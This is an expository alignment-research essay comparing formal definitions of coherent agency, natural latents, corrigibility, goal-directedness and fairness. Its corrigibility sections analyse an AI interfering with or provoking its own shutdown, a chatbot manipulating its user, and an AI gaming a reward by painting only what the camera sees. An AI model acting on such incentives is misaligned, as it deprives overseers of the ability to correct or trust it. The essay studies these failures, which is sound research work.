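- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
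- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

Alignment researchers usually conclude from these results that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes pursue a dominated strategy. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that none of the results supports this claim. Dominated strategies don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem or in Savage's. Dutch-book arguments constrain beliefs, so they don't rule out circular preferences. Wald's theorem comes closest, and Yudkowsky considers it the real argument for expected utility, but it assumes completeness. Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper by Steve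 Omohundro, who overlooked the completeness assumption.

The four theorems therefore do not provide four equivalent definitions of a rational agent. The relevant equivalence is between avoiding dominated strategies and maximizing expected utility, and it fails if an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies.

### An agent that cannot compare an egg with an album

In Thornley's example, an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference, it has a preferential gap. No utility function can represent these preferences, because if the egg and the album had equal utility, the agent would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album, and if they had unequal utility, it would already prefer one of them.

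Now suppose the agent owns the egg and knows it will receive two offers. It can swap the egg for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap gives it something it likes less than what it holds at the time, so it might accept both and end up a dollar poorer.

The agent can avoid this by following Thornley's policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg then refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album. Thornley shows that the policy blocks every money pump for completeness and never conflicts with the agent's preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices.

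Wentworth had earlier suggested that such an agent should trade only for something it strictly prefers. This also blocks the loss, but if the last offer is the egg plus a dollar, the agent never gets the chance to gain the dollar because it refuses to give up the egg for the album. A better rule is for the agent to plan ahead by listing every outcome it can reach, crossing out any that is worse than another on the list, and carrying out a plan that leads to one of the rest.

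| Rule | Last offer is the egg minus $1 | Last offer is the egg plus $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any swap that isn't for something worse | Egg minus $1 | Egg plus $1 |
| Swap only for something strictly better | Egg | Egg |
| Plan ahead | Egg or album | Album or egg plus $1 |

Only the planner avoids a dominated result in both columns. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Sami Petersen formalized a rule like the planner's and proved that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. The planner is what cryptographers would call a separation between two definitions, because it avoids dominated strategies without maximizing expected utility.

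Doubts about completeness are older than this dispute. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, even as an ideal. The paper drops the axiom and derives a family of utility functions instead of one. For example, one function might value the egg at 100 and the album at 50, while another reverses these values, and both add 1 for each dollar. If the agent prefers an option only when both functions rank it higher, it prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but still can't compare either with the album. Dropping completeness gives a different representation of rational choice, just as Schnorr's changes to Martin-Löf's definition of randomness led to a different class of random sequences.

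### Replies to Thornley

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends completeness by adding the premise that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen. On this view, an agent that holds the album can't reject the egg minus a dollar on the grounds that it used to have the egg. Accepting the second swap is therefore rational, so if the two swaps together are irrational, the mistake must be the first one. Gustafsson uses this result to construct trades in which incomplete preferences force an agent to lose. Thornley answers that what matters for alignment is what advanced AI systems will actually do, and they may well consider past options because doing so protects them. He adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness.

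The same premise matters for independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both preferences, because the second pair of gambles is the first with every chance of winning halved. In Yudkowsky's example, the person gets to play the first pair only if a coin lands tails. Before the toss, they pay a penny to switch to the $5 million gamble, and after tails they pay another to switch back to the certain million. Someone who sticks to their original plan would refuse to pay the second penny. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved that independence follows if an agent both keeps to its plans and considers only what can still happen. An agent that keeps to its plans but also considers what might have happened can violate independence without losing money.

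A commenter on Thornley's essay objected that his definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow, and would count any proof that certain principles imply a certain property. The commenter added that an AI could violate the axioms in one trivial case that never arises and still be just as powerful. Both points are fair, but Thornley was denying a weaker claim, that every agent which doesn't maximize expected utility pursues a dominated strategy in at least one situation. Preferential gaps also needn't be trivial. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the usual way of collecting human preferences to train AI, which makes people choose between two options even if they can't compare them. These forced choices can make rational people look irrational.

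Wentworth has argued both sides of this question. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he cited ideal financial markets as a counterexample, because nobody can extract money from them, yet they don't in general act like a single agent with a utility function. A year later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argued that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies, because an agent could do better by committing itself to more complete preferences.

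For example, suppose an agent prefers an option only if two utility functions, U and V, both rank it higher. Tomorrow a coin toss will decide which of two swaps it can make. One raises U by 3 and lowers V by 1, and the other lowers U by 1 and raises V by 3. If the agent waits for the toss, it will refuse either swap, because each lowers one of the utilities. If it commits today to accepting whichever swap comes up, it gains an average of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 in both U and V. It then behaves like an agent that maximizes U + V.

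This argument is strong against trading only for strict improvements, but weaker against planning ahead. The planner already rules out refusing both swaps, but it may still plan to accept only the one that favors U, for an average gain of 1.5 in U and an average loss of 0.5 in V. This plan is neither better nor worse than accepting both, and it is consistent with maximizing 9U + V.

If a planner can randomize among finitely many plans, every plan it might choose maximizes some weighted sum of U and V. Its behavior within one fully planned problem can therefore look just like expected-utility maximization. But its preferences don't determine the weights, and it may use different ones in the next problem. An observer who infers a utility function from its first choice may therefore mispredict its next choice. Whether this agent counts as an exception depends on whether the utility function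 has to stay the same from one problem to the next.

Without some such requirement, the claim that an agent maximizes utility is empty. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that any behavior is consistent with coherence, because the agent might value that exact history above all others. For example, a person who pays a penny to trade in a circle might enjoy the trading itself. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell avoid this problem by assigning value only to the state of the world at a final time. If that state includes both the pizza and the money, a person who wants more money makes a mistake by paying to end up with the same slice.

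The agreement among the theorems is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests when he compares them to many spotlights. The theorems come from different fields, and he says the proofs are hard. But Savage's theorem is of the same type as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and every theorem in the table whose conclusion is a single utility function assumes completeness.

Even the standard Dutch-book argument makes a version of this assumption, since it requires a bookmaker to buy and sell each bet at the same price. A cautious bookmaker might buy a $1 bet on heads for 40 cents, sell it for 60, and do the same for tails. No combination of these bets guarantees the bookmaker a loss, even though no single probability describes the bookmaker's beliefs. The theorems' results were therefore almost certain to agree that an agent must be able to compare everything, which makes their agreement weak evidence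 for that claim. It is better evidence that an agent which can already compare everything should maximize expected utility.

### Concepts that two agents can both recover

Two people, or a person and an AI, may predict the world equally well while thinking about it in different terms. In *Natural Latents*, part of their other project, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts can be translated into the other's. They represent a concept as a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly.

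Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A natural latent Λ satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂. One can therefore leave out either part and still recover Λ.

Suppose Alice and Bob each receive a letter reporting two coin tosses. The first toss is the same in both letters, but each letter has its own independent second toss. The shared toss is a natural latent. The pair of tosses in Alice's letter satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because Bob's letter doesn't reveal her second toss. A constant satisfies redundancy, since anyone can work it out, but not mediation.

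Any variable Λ that satisfies mediation determines any variable R that satisfies redundancy. To prove this for discrete R, fix a value of Λ and let q be the probability that R then equals some value r. One can calculate R from X₁ or from X₂, and the two results always match, so the probability that both equal r is q. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so this probability is also q × q. Therefore q = q², so q is 0 or 1. Since this holds for every r, R has only one possible value once Λ is known.

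Any two natural latents for the same parts therefore determine each other, so they contain the same information. A natural latent is also the smallest variable that satisfies mediation and the largest that satisfies redundancy.

Wentworth and Lorell then prove that natural latents are exactly the concepts with guaranteed translation. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure that her latent is determined by Bob's, whatever latent Bob has, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The result just proved gives the "if" direction. For the other direction, X₁ satisfies mediation, since X₂ is trivially independent of X₁ once X₁ is known, and the same holds for X₂ by symmetry. Bob's latent could therefore be either X₁ or X₂. Alice's guarantee must hold in both cases, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine her latent,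 which is the redundancy condition.

### What two batches of coin flips share

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell allow errors, measured in bits. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once the latent is known. The redundancy error is how much uncertainty about the latent remains after seeing one part. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a variable with mediation error m determines a variable with redundancy error r to within m + 2r bits.

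In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, with every bias equally likely beforehand. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches are independent once it is known. The two batches usually have the same majority, heads or tails. Seeing the second batch therefore leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then implies that the bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

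The majority isn't itself a good natural latent, because it leaves out most of what the batches share. A rough calculation shows that the two batches have about 3.9 bits of information in common. More detailed summaries of the first batch capture more of this, but are harder to recover from the second:

| Summary of the first batch | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.06 bits | 2.9 bits |
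| Which tenth of the scale the share of heads falls in | 0.44 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Exact number of heads | 6.1 bits | 0 bits |

More flips don't remove this trade-off. With 100,000 flips per batch and a scale divided into hundredths, the errors are about 0.46 and 1.0 bits, almost the same as with 1,000 flips and tenths. They are smaller relative to the information the batches share, which is now 7.2 bits. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent between two halves of a long series of rolls. For a coin, at least, the approximation is good in relative terms, but with summaries like these the absolute error doesn't shrink toward zero.

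### Two older definitions of common information

In the 1970s, information theorists proposed two ways to measure what a pair of random variables has in common. In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much randomness two people could agree on if each saw one of the variables and they couldn't communicate. Their measure is the entropy of the largest variable that satisfies redundancy. In 1975 Aaron Wyner asked how much shared randomness two separate machines would need to generate the pair. His measure is the least information that a variable satisfying mediation can carry about the pair.

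For finite variables, the two measures agree exactly when a natural latent exists. Write I(X₁; X₂) for the mutual information between the parts and H(R) for the entropy of R. For any R that satisfies redundancy,

I(X₁; X₂) = H(R) + I(X₁; X₂ | R).

The last term can't be negative, so Gács and Körner's measure is at most the mutual information. Wyner's is at least the mutual information, because any variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent must contain all the information they share. So if the two measures are equal, both equal the mutual information. The last term is then zero for the largest R, so R also satisfies mediation and is a natural latent. Conversely, for a natural latent the last term is zero, so its entropy equals the mutual information, and so do both measures.

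In the example of the letters, both measures equal 1 bit. If X₁ is instead a fair coin toss and X₂ is a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, no exact natural latent exists. Gács and Körner's measure is then 0, the mutual information is 0.53 bits and Wyner's measure is 0.87 bits.

This agreement is more informative than the theorem about guaranteed translation. Wentworth and Lorell wrote both sides of that theorem's equivalence, and half of the proof just notes that Bob may use raw observations as his latent. If Bob had to use something more compact, that half might fail. Gács, Körner and Wyner started from different communication problems decades earlier, and nobody adjusted their measures to fit natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell present natural latents without citing this earlier work. The noisy copy also shows that the measures can disagree.

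But they usually disagree, so they support natural latents only as an ideal case. Even one copying error in a million reduces Gács and Körner's measure from 1 bit to 0. Allowing approximation is sensible, because at that error rate the original toss has a redundancy error of only about 0.00002 bits.

None of these results shows that the concepts people most want an AI to share, such as honesty or harm, are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell point out that children learn words from very few examples and that different neural networks develop similar internal representations, which they take as evidence that minds tend to converge on the same concepts. This evidence makes natural latents worth looking for, but it doesn't test the two conditions directly.

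The theorems also assume a fixed probability distribution, which an optimizer may change. Wentworth and Lorell use the color of a bicycle as an example of redundancy, because any small patch of a photograph reveals it. An AI rewarded for producing red bicycles might paint only the side that faces the camera. The painted patches would then no longer reveal the color of the rest, so optimizing for the color would make it fail the redundancy condition.

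## Alignment concepts whose definitions conflict or remain unconnected

Theorems connect some definitions of rational agency with one another and connect natural latents with older measures of common information. Corrigibility and goal-directedness each have several formal definitions, but researchers have proved little about how the definitions of each concept relate to one another. Researchers have proved that some popular definitions of fairness in prediction conflict.

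### What a corrigible system must do

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction, including shutdown. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist correction, because it will usually achieve less of that goal if someone turns it off or changes the goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives four informal criteria. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report that they are broken. It preserves people's ability to correct it, even when it builds other agents.

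For an agent with a shutdown button, they turned these criteria into five requirements on its utility function:

1. The agent has a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent this.
3. It has no reason to press the button or get someone else to press it.
4. It has a reason to build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

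They knew of no utility function that met all five. The obvious attempt is to reward the normal goal if nobody presses the button and to reward shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the normal goal is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can give up 1 unit of its normal goal to lower this chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected utility depends on the reward for shutting down:

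| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make pressing unlikely | Make pressing likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent interferes with the button when the reward is 2 and provokes its own shutdown when the reward is 20. A reward of 10 removes both incentives. But an agent that is indifferent to the button also has no reason to keep it working or to avoid building successors that ignore it.

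### Obeying the user and knowing what the user wants

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define corrigibility by what an agent does and what results, not by its incentives. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: the agent is certain to shut down if the user asks, even in situations where the user in fact never asks.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the user asks for shutdown whenever, given what the user knows, letting it continue is worse on average than stopping it.
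- Caution: shutting the agent down would leave the user, on average, no worse off than some neutral level.

Together, the user's vigilance and the agent's obedience and caution guarantee that the agent benefits the user, or at least does no harm on average. A vigilant user asks the agent to stop whenever continuing is worse than stopping, and an obedient agent stops. The average result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution ensures that always stopping is at least neutral for the user. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

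Carey and Everitt's second definition, shutdown alignment, requires only that the agent shut down whenever continuing is worse, whether or not anyone asks. Every instructable agent is shutdown aligned, but the converse is false. For example, a chatbot could manipulate its user into asking for the opposite of what the user wants, then do the opposite of what the user asks. It would always stop when it should, despite being manipulative and disobedient. The paper proves a partial converse for cautious agents that don't always shut down, control their own shutdown and are sufficiently unsure what the user wants. Such an agent can be shutdown aligned only by keeping the user vigilant and obeying the user's requests.

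Carey and Everitt's closest result to an equivalence concerns non-obstruction, which Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 as the reason to want corrigibility. An agent is non-obstructive if its users would do at least as well with it as they would if it were shut down, even if their values and behavior changed. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change that keeps the user vigilant. To prove that non-obstruction implies obedience, they take a situation in which the agent would disobey and imagine a user who asks for shutdown there and suffers enormously if the agent continues. The manipulative chatbot fails the non-obstruction test if its user comes to care only about being obeyed.

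This equivalence is weak evidence that either definition is correct. Turner proposed non-obstruction to explain corrigibility, so the two ideas were connected from the start. The theorem also covers only changes that preserve vigilance, so a term from one definition limits the scope of the other. Some limit is necessary, because an obedient agent can't protect users who stop paying attention. But choosing this limit brings the definitions closer together, as Sloan's switch to circuits did for encryption.

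Instructability also differs from what Soares and colleagues described. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant user would let the agent continue, so the agent can be instructable while violating Soares and colleagues' criterion on manipulation. That criterion concerns what the agent attempts, so it would need a definition of intent.

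### Formal proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the opposite counterexample. It translates the criteria of Soares and colleagues into a game in which an assistant can act, wait for a human's decision or shut down. An assistant can meet the criteria that apply to a single round and still do harm on average, for instance by waiting for approval from someone who approves everything. Every instructable agent is beneficial, so this assistant isn't instructable, and neither definition implies the other.

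Nayebi's own proposal ranks five objectives: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The first four have such large weights that success at the task can't outweigh them. If the human is vigilant and shutting down is harmless on average, the resulting assistant is shutdown instructable and therefore beneficial. This connects two frameworks in one direction, but only under those two conditions, which the criteria lack.

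Nayebi also proves that no single reward can produce corrigible behavior in every environment of a certain kind, and takes this as a reason to separate the objectives. But the weighted total of the five objectives is also a single number. The impossibility proof relies on an action that overwrites the agent's reward, and the one-round game has no such action. So the impossibility result doesn't by itself show that separating the objectives is what makes the assistant corrigible.

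*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* requires that an agent can be turned off safely, that it neither block nor force its shutdown, and that it otherwise work effectively. These requirements closely follow Soares and colleagues' criteria for corrigibility but omit the one about successor agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines Thornley's theorem that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if it keeps running will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button. The conditions include that the agent's preferences are transitive and that its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. The theorem explains why corrigibility is difficult but doesn't offer another definition of it.

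In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson (2025) calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes, including retraining and shutdown, that people request through designated channels. The paper's method turns nearly any goal into a corrigible one by having the agent pursue, one step at a time, the reward it would expect if it could block updates without penalty, so it gains nothing by blocking them.

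Some researchers use "corrigibility" to mean something other than accepting shutdown. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes "structural incorrigibility" as a system's loss of the capacity to learn from correction after it has modified itself. Such a system could still shut down promptly whenever asked. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which revise a whole passage over several steps. It uses "corrigibility" to mean the extent to which current evidence controls a model's output after the model has committed to parts of an answer. A model could be highly corrigible in this sense and still resist shutdown.

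There seems to be no published proof that two independently proposed definitions of corrigibility are equivalent. Most formal work on shutdown starts from the 2015 criteria, so a proof that two of these definitions agree would be weaker evidence than the agreement between Yao's definition and Goldwasser and Micali's.

### Three tests of whether a thermostat has a goal

Researchers worry about AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended, so they want to know when a system has a goal at all. Three formal definitions of having a goal start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that we may treat something as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict what it does. We can compare them using a thermostat that turns a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm.

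Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use Bayes' rule. They compare how well two kinds of explanation predict a system's behavior. A device explanation specifies a response to each input, while an agent explanation specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for it. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, then

Pr(agent | behavior) = G / (G + D),

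where G and D are the probabilities that the agent and device explanations give to the observed behavior.

Suppose the thermostat responds correctly to five cold readings and five warm ones. The device explanation assigns an unknown probability of turning the heater on to each kind of reading, with every value equally likely beforehand. The probability of five correct responses is then 1/6 for cold readings and 1/6 for warm ones, so D = 1/36. The agent explanation has a single unknown error rate. If the goal is a comfortable room, the probability of ten correct actions is 1/11. If the goal is instead to make the room as hot as possible, or to make it as cold as possible, half the actions are correct and the probability is 1/2,772. Averaging over these three goals gives G = 0.0305, so the thermostat is an agent with probability 52%.

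This fits Orseau and colleagues' informal remark that a thermostat is on a "knife edge", since both descriptions are about equally simple. But the result depends on the observer. After 100 correct responses, half to cold readings, the probability rises to 90%. With the original ten readings but 20 possible goals, 19 of which fit half the actions, it falls to 15%. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

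*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would change its behavior if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

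By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues concluded in 2022 that most systems trained by reinforcement learning are not agents after training, because their behavior is fixed. That conclusion doesn't apply to a language model that reads a note about the new wiring and reverses its commands.

The third definition, from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues' *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), measures how well a given goal predicts a system's behavior. For every possible level of success at that goal, from worst to best, they model a system that is as random as that level allows. They choose the model that best predicts the observed behavior. The score is the average log probability that this model gives to the system's actions, minus the same average for random guessing.

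The thermostat has two actions, and random guessing gives each a probability of ½. A thermostat that always responds correctly scores ln 1 − ln ½ = 0.69 for the goal of a comfortable room, which is the maximum for one decision between two actions. One that is right 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that responds at random scores 0.

The definitions therefore classify the ordinary thermostat differently. It has the maximum score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, isn't an agent according to Kenton and colleagues, and has a 52% probability of being an agent under the assumptions above. The difference is clearer if the heater is rewired so that the thermostat makes the room worse every time. If the readings are still half cold and half warm, its score stays at 0.69, because MacDermott and colleagues count consistently defeating a goal as being as goal-directed as achieving it, although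 they mention that such scores could be made negative. The Bayesian probability stays at 52%, because an error rate of 100% was as likely beforehand as an error rate of 0%.

The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a woman knows that her heater is broken and flips its switch at random. Her score on the predictive measure for the goal of a comfortable room is 0, because the switch has no effect on the temperature. But if somebody repaired the heater and told her, she would start to use it properly, so she is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. No minimum score on the predictive measure would make the two definitions equivalent.

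### Later comparisons of the three

Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both the causal definition and the predictive measure, and their groups have openly acknowledged the differences. Kenton and colleagues objected that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe could count as an agent even though it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. MacDermott and colleagues later criticized the causal definition because it requires someone to label certain variables as mechanisms. The mouse and cheese in their main example can be described with or without these labels, but only the labeled version contains an agent under the causal definition.

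They also acknowledge that their measure depends on which variables one considers. A thermostat stuck on "on" scores the maximum if the goal is about the position of its switch. The measure also gives different scores to equally successful behavior. In an experiment on a small grid, they enlarged the target area from one square to four, and the score of the best possible behavior fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easier goal is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it. They suggest measuring how well a goal predicts behavior after changes to the environment, which would bring their definition closer to Kenton and colleagues', but they leave this to future work.

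*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes another measure and refers to mathematical equivalences in connection with Orseau and colleagues' test. The measure and the test both rely on Dennett's idea, so agreement between them would be less informative than agreement with a definition that doesn't. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one candidate, a test of intentionality that Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical texts. It scores purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and the thermostat would probably score poorly on foresight. Nobody seems to have formally compared this test with the other three.

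*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measure shows only how well some formal model fits a system. One reason is that goals can be more or less specific. A thermostat's behavior fits "keep the room at 20 degrees" and "keep the room at 20 degrees while the window is shut" equally well until someone opens the window. Another reason is that standard single-agent models can't represent two agents whose decisions depend on each other, and the models that can are often too hard to compute.

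The first reason makes it hard to say which goal a system has, but there may still be a fact about whether the system adapts to changes. Rewiring a heater, for example, could show whether it adapts. Their conclusion is more convincing for the Bayesian test, which explicitly depends on the observer's assumptions.

### How fairness definitions conflict

Courts in the United States have used software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that one such tool, COMPAS, was biased. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, it had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed why both claims were correct.

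Take a group in which a share p of people will reoffend, called the base rate. The tool flags people as high risk. Its precision v is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, and its miss rate m is the share of reoffenders it fails to flag. In a group of N people, it correctly flags p(1 − m)N. For each correct flag there are (1 − v)/v false ones, so the number of false alarms is p(1 − m)N × (1 − v)/v. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives

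false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false-alarm rates must differ. Suppose the precision is 0.8 and the miss rate is 20% in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
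| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to receive a high-risk rating as one in group B. If high-risk defendants get three years in prison and the others get one, harmless people in group A serve 0.3 years more on average than those in group B. In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and miss rates were equal across the two groups, the false-alarm rate would have to be 1.63 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was larger because the tool also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders.

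Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration: in each group, a share s of the people with score s reoffend.
- Balance for reoffenders: reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for others: people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

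All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. To see why, let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else, in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, and therefore x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

For base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, this gives x = 1 − y and x = ¼(1 − y). Both can hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, so every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

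This kind of conflict is stronger than the separations in cryptography, where a different scheme may still meet both definitions. Here, apart from the exceptions, no tool can meet all the definitions.

### A wrong definition or a word with several meanings

The three conditions look like versions of one idea. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that each seems to require scores that work equally well in every group. Their proof shows that either fairness is usually impossible or at least one of the conditions is not necessary for it. The proof doesn't show which, and they decline to recommend any of the three.

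*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that false-alarm rates are a poor guide to how a group fares, because they depend on how risk is distributed within the group. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people arrested from group A who will not reoffend, a false-alarm rate of 20%. If the police arrest 500 more people from the group who pose no danger, and the tool flags none of them, the rate falls to 10%, even though nobody has benefited and 500 more harmless people have been arrested. Less accurate predictions can also lower the rate.

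This is a good objection to using equal false-alarm rates as the whole definition of fairness. Like the objection to Schnorr's definition of randomness, it compares the definition directly with the informal idea and doesn't depend on the conflict. But false-alarm rates still matter. Precision tells a judge who sees a high-risk rating how likely the defendant is to reoffend, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know the false-alarm rate, the chance of being rated high-risk anyway. Both concern fairness, and knowing one doesn't settle the other. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and notes that a tool that meets a statistical criterion can still cause unequal harm, depending on how people use it. The best explanation for the conflict is therefore that several ideas share the word "fairness", even if some of the definitions are also flawed.

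Some definitions of fairness are connected. Under a legal rule of thumb, a selection process has a disparate impact on a minority if it selects minority applicants at no more than 80% of the rate for others. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) relates this rule to how accurately someone can predict an applicant's group. Suppose a firm selects 40% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants, a ratio of exactly 80%. Someone who guesses that every selected applicant belongs to the majority and every rejected one to the minority misclassifies 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority, an average error of 45%. In general, if the process selects a share β of the minority, a disparate impact is possible exactly when someone can guess the group with an average error of at most ½ − β/8. The two definitions come from law and machine learning, but connecting them takes only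 a line of algebra, much as it does for differential privacy and an observer's error rates.

### The definitions side by side

| Concept | Definitions | Origins | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | Obedience with vigilance; non-obstruction | Carey and Everitt; Turner's account of why corrigibility matters | Equivalent for changes that preserve vigilance |
| Corrigibility | Shutdown instructability; shutdown alignment | Both from Carey and Everitt | One-way: the first implies the second |
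| Corrigibility | Criteria of Soares and colleagues; shutdown instructability | The second adapts the first | Neither implies the other |
| Corrigibility | Shutdown instructability; accepting changes to goals; capacity to learn from correction | Causal models; training of agents; self-modifying systems | Not compared |
| Goal-directedness | Bayesian test; adaptation to changed effects; predictive measure | All start from Dennett | Different verdicts on a thermostat |
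| Goal-directedness | The same three; test of intentionality | Dennett; case law and philosophy | Not compared |
| Fairness | Equal precision; equal error rates | Northpointe; ProPublica | Conflicting, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect |
| Fairness | No disparate impact; group hard to predict | Law; machine learning | Equivalent |
| Coherent agency | Avoiding dominated strategies; maximizing expected utility | Economics, statistics and philosophy | Equivalent only under added assumptions such as completeness |
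| Shared concepts | Natural latents; equality of two measures of common information | Alignment research; information theory | Equivalent for exact latents of finite variables |

### Two explanations for the missing equivalences

One explanation for these unconnected definitions is that the field is young. Carey and Everitt wrote in 2023 that research on corrigibility still lacked a general framework and a formal definition, and few people have worked on the problem. The definitions also often describe different objects. Soares and colleagues wrote requirements for a utility function, Carey and Everitt defined a property of an agent together with its user, and Rubi Hudson's definition applies to goals. An equivalence proof can't begin until someone describes all of these in one model. Cryptographers had an easier start because they agreed on a model with a sender, a receiver and an eavesdropper.

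The field's youth doesn't fully explain why these definitions conflict or remain unconnected. Cryptographers proved their three definitions equivalent four years after proposing them, and more than a decade has passed since Soares and colleagues published their criteria. If lack of time were the only problem, definitions should start to agree once someone puts them in a common framework. Carey and Everitt did this for corrigibility and found one limited equivalence, several one-way implications and a counterexample.

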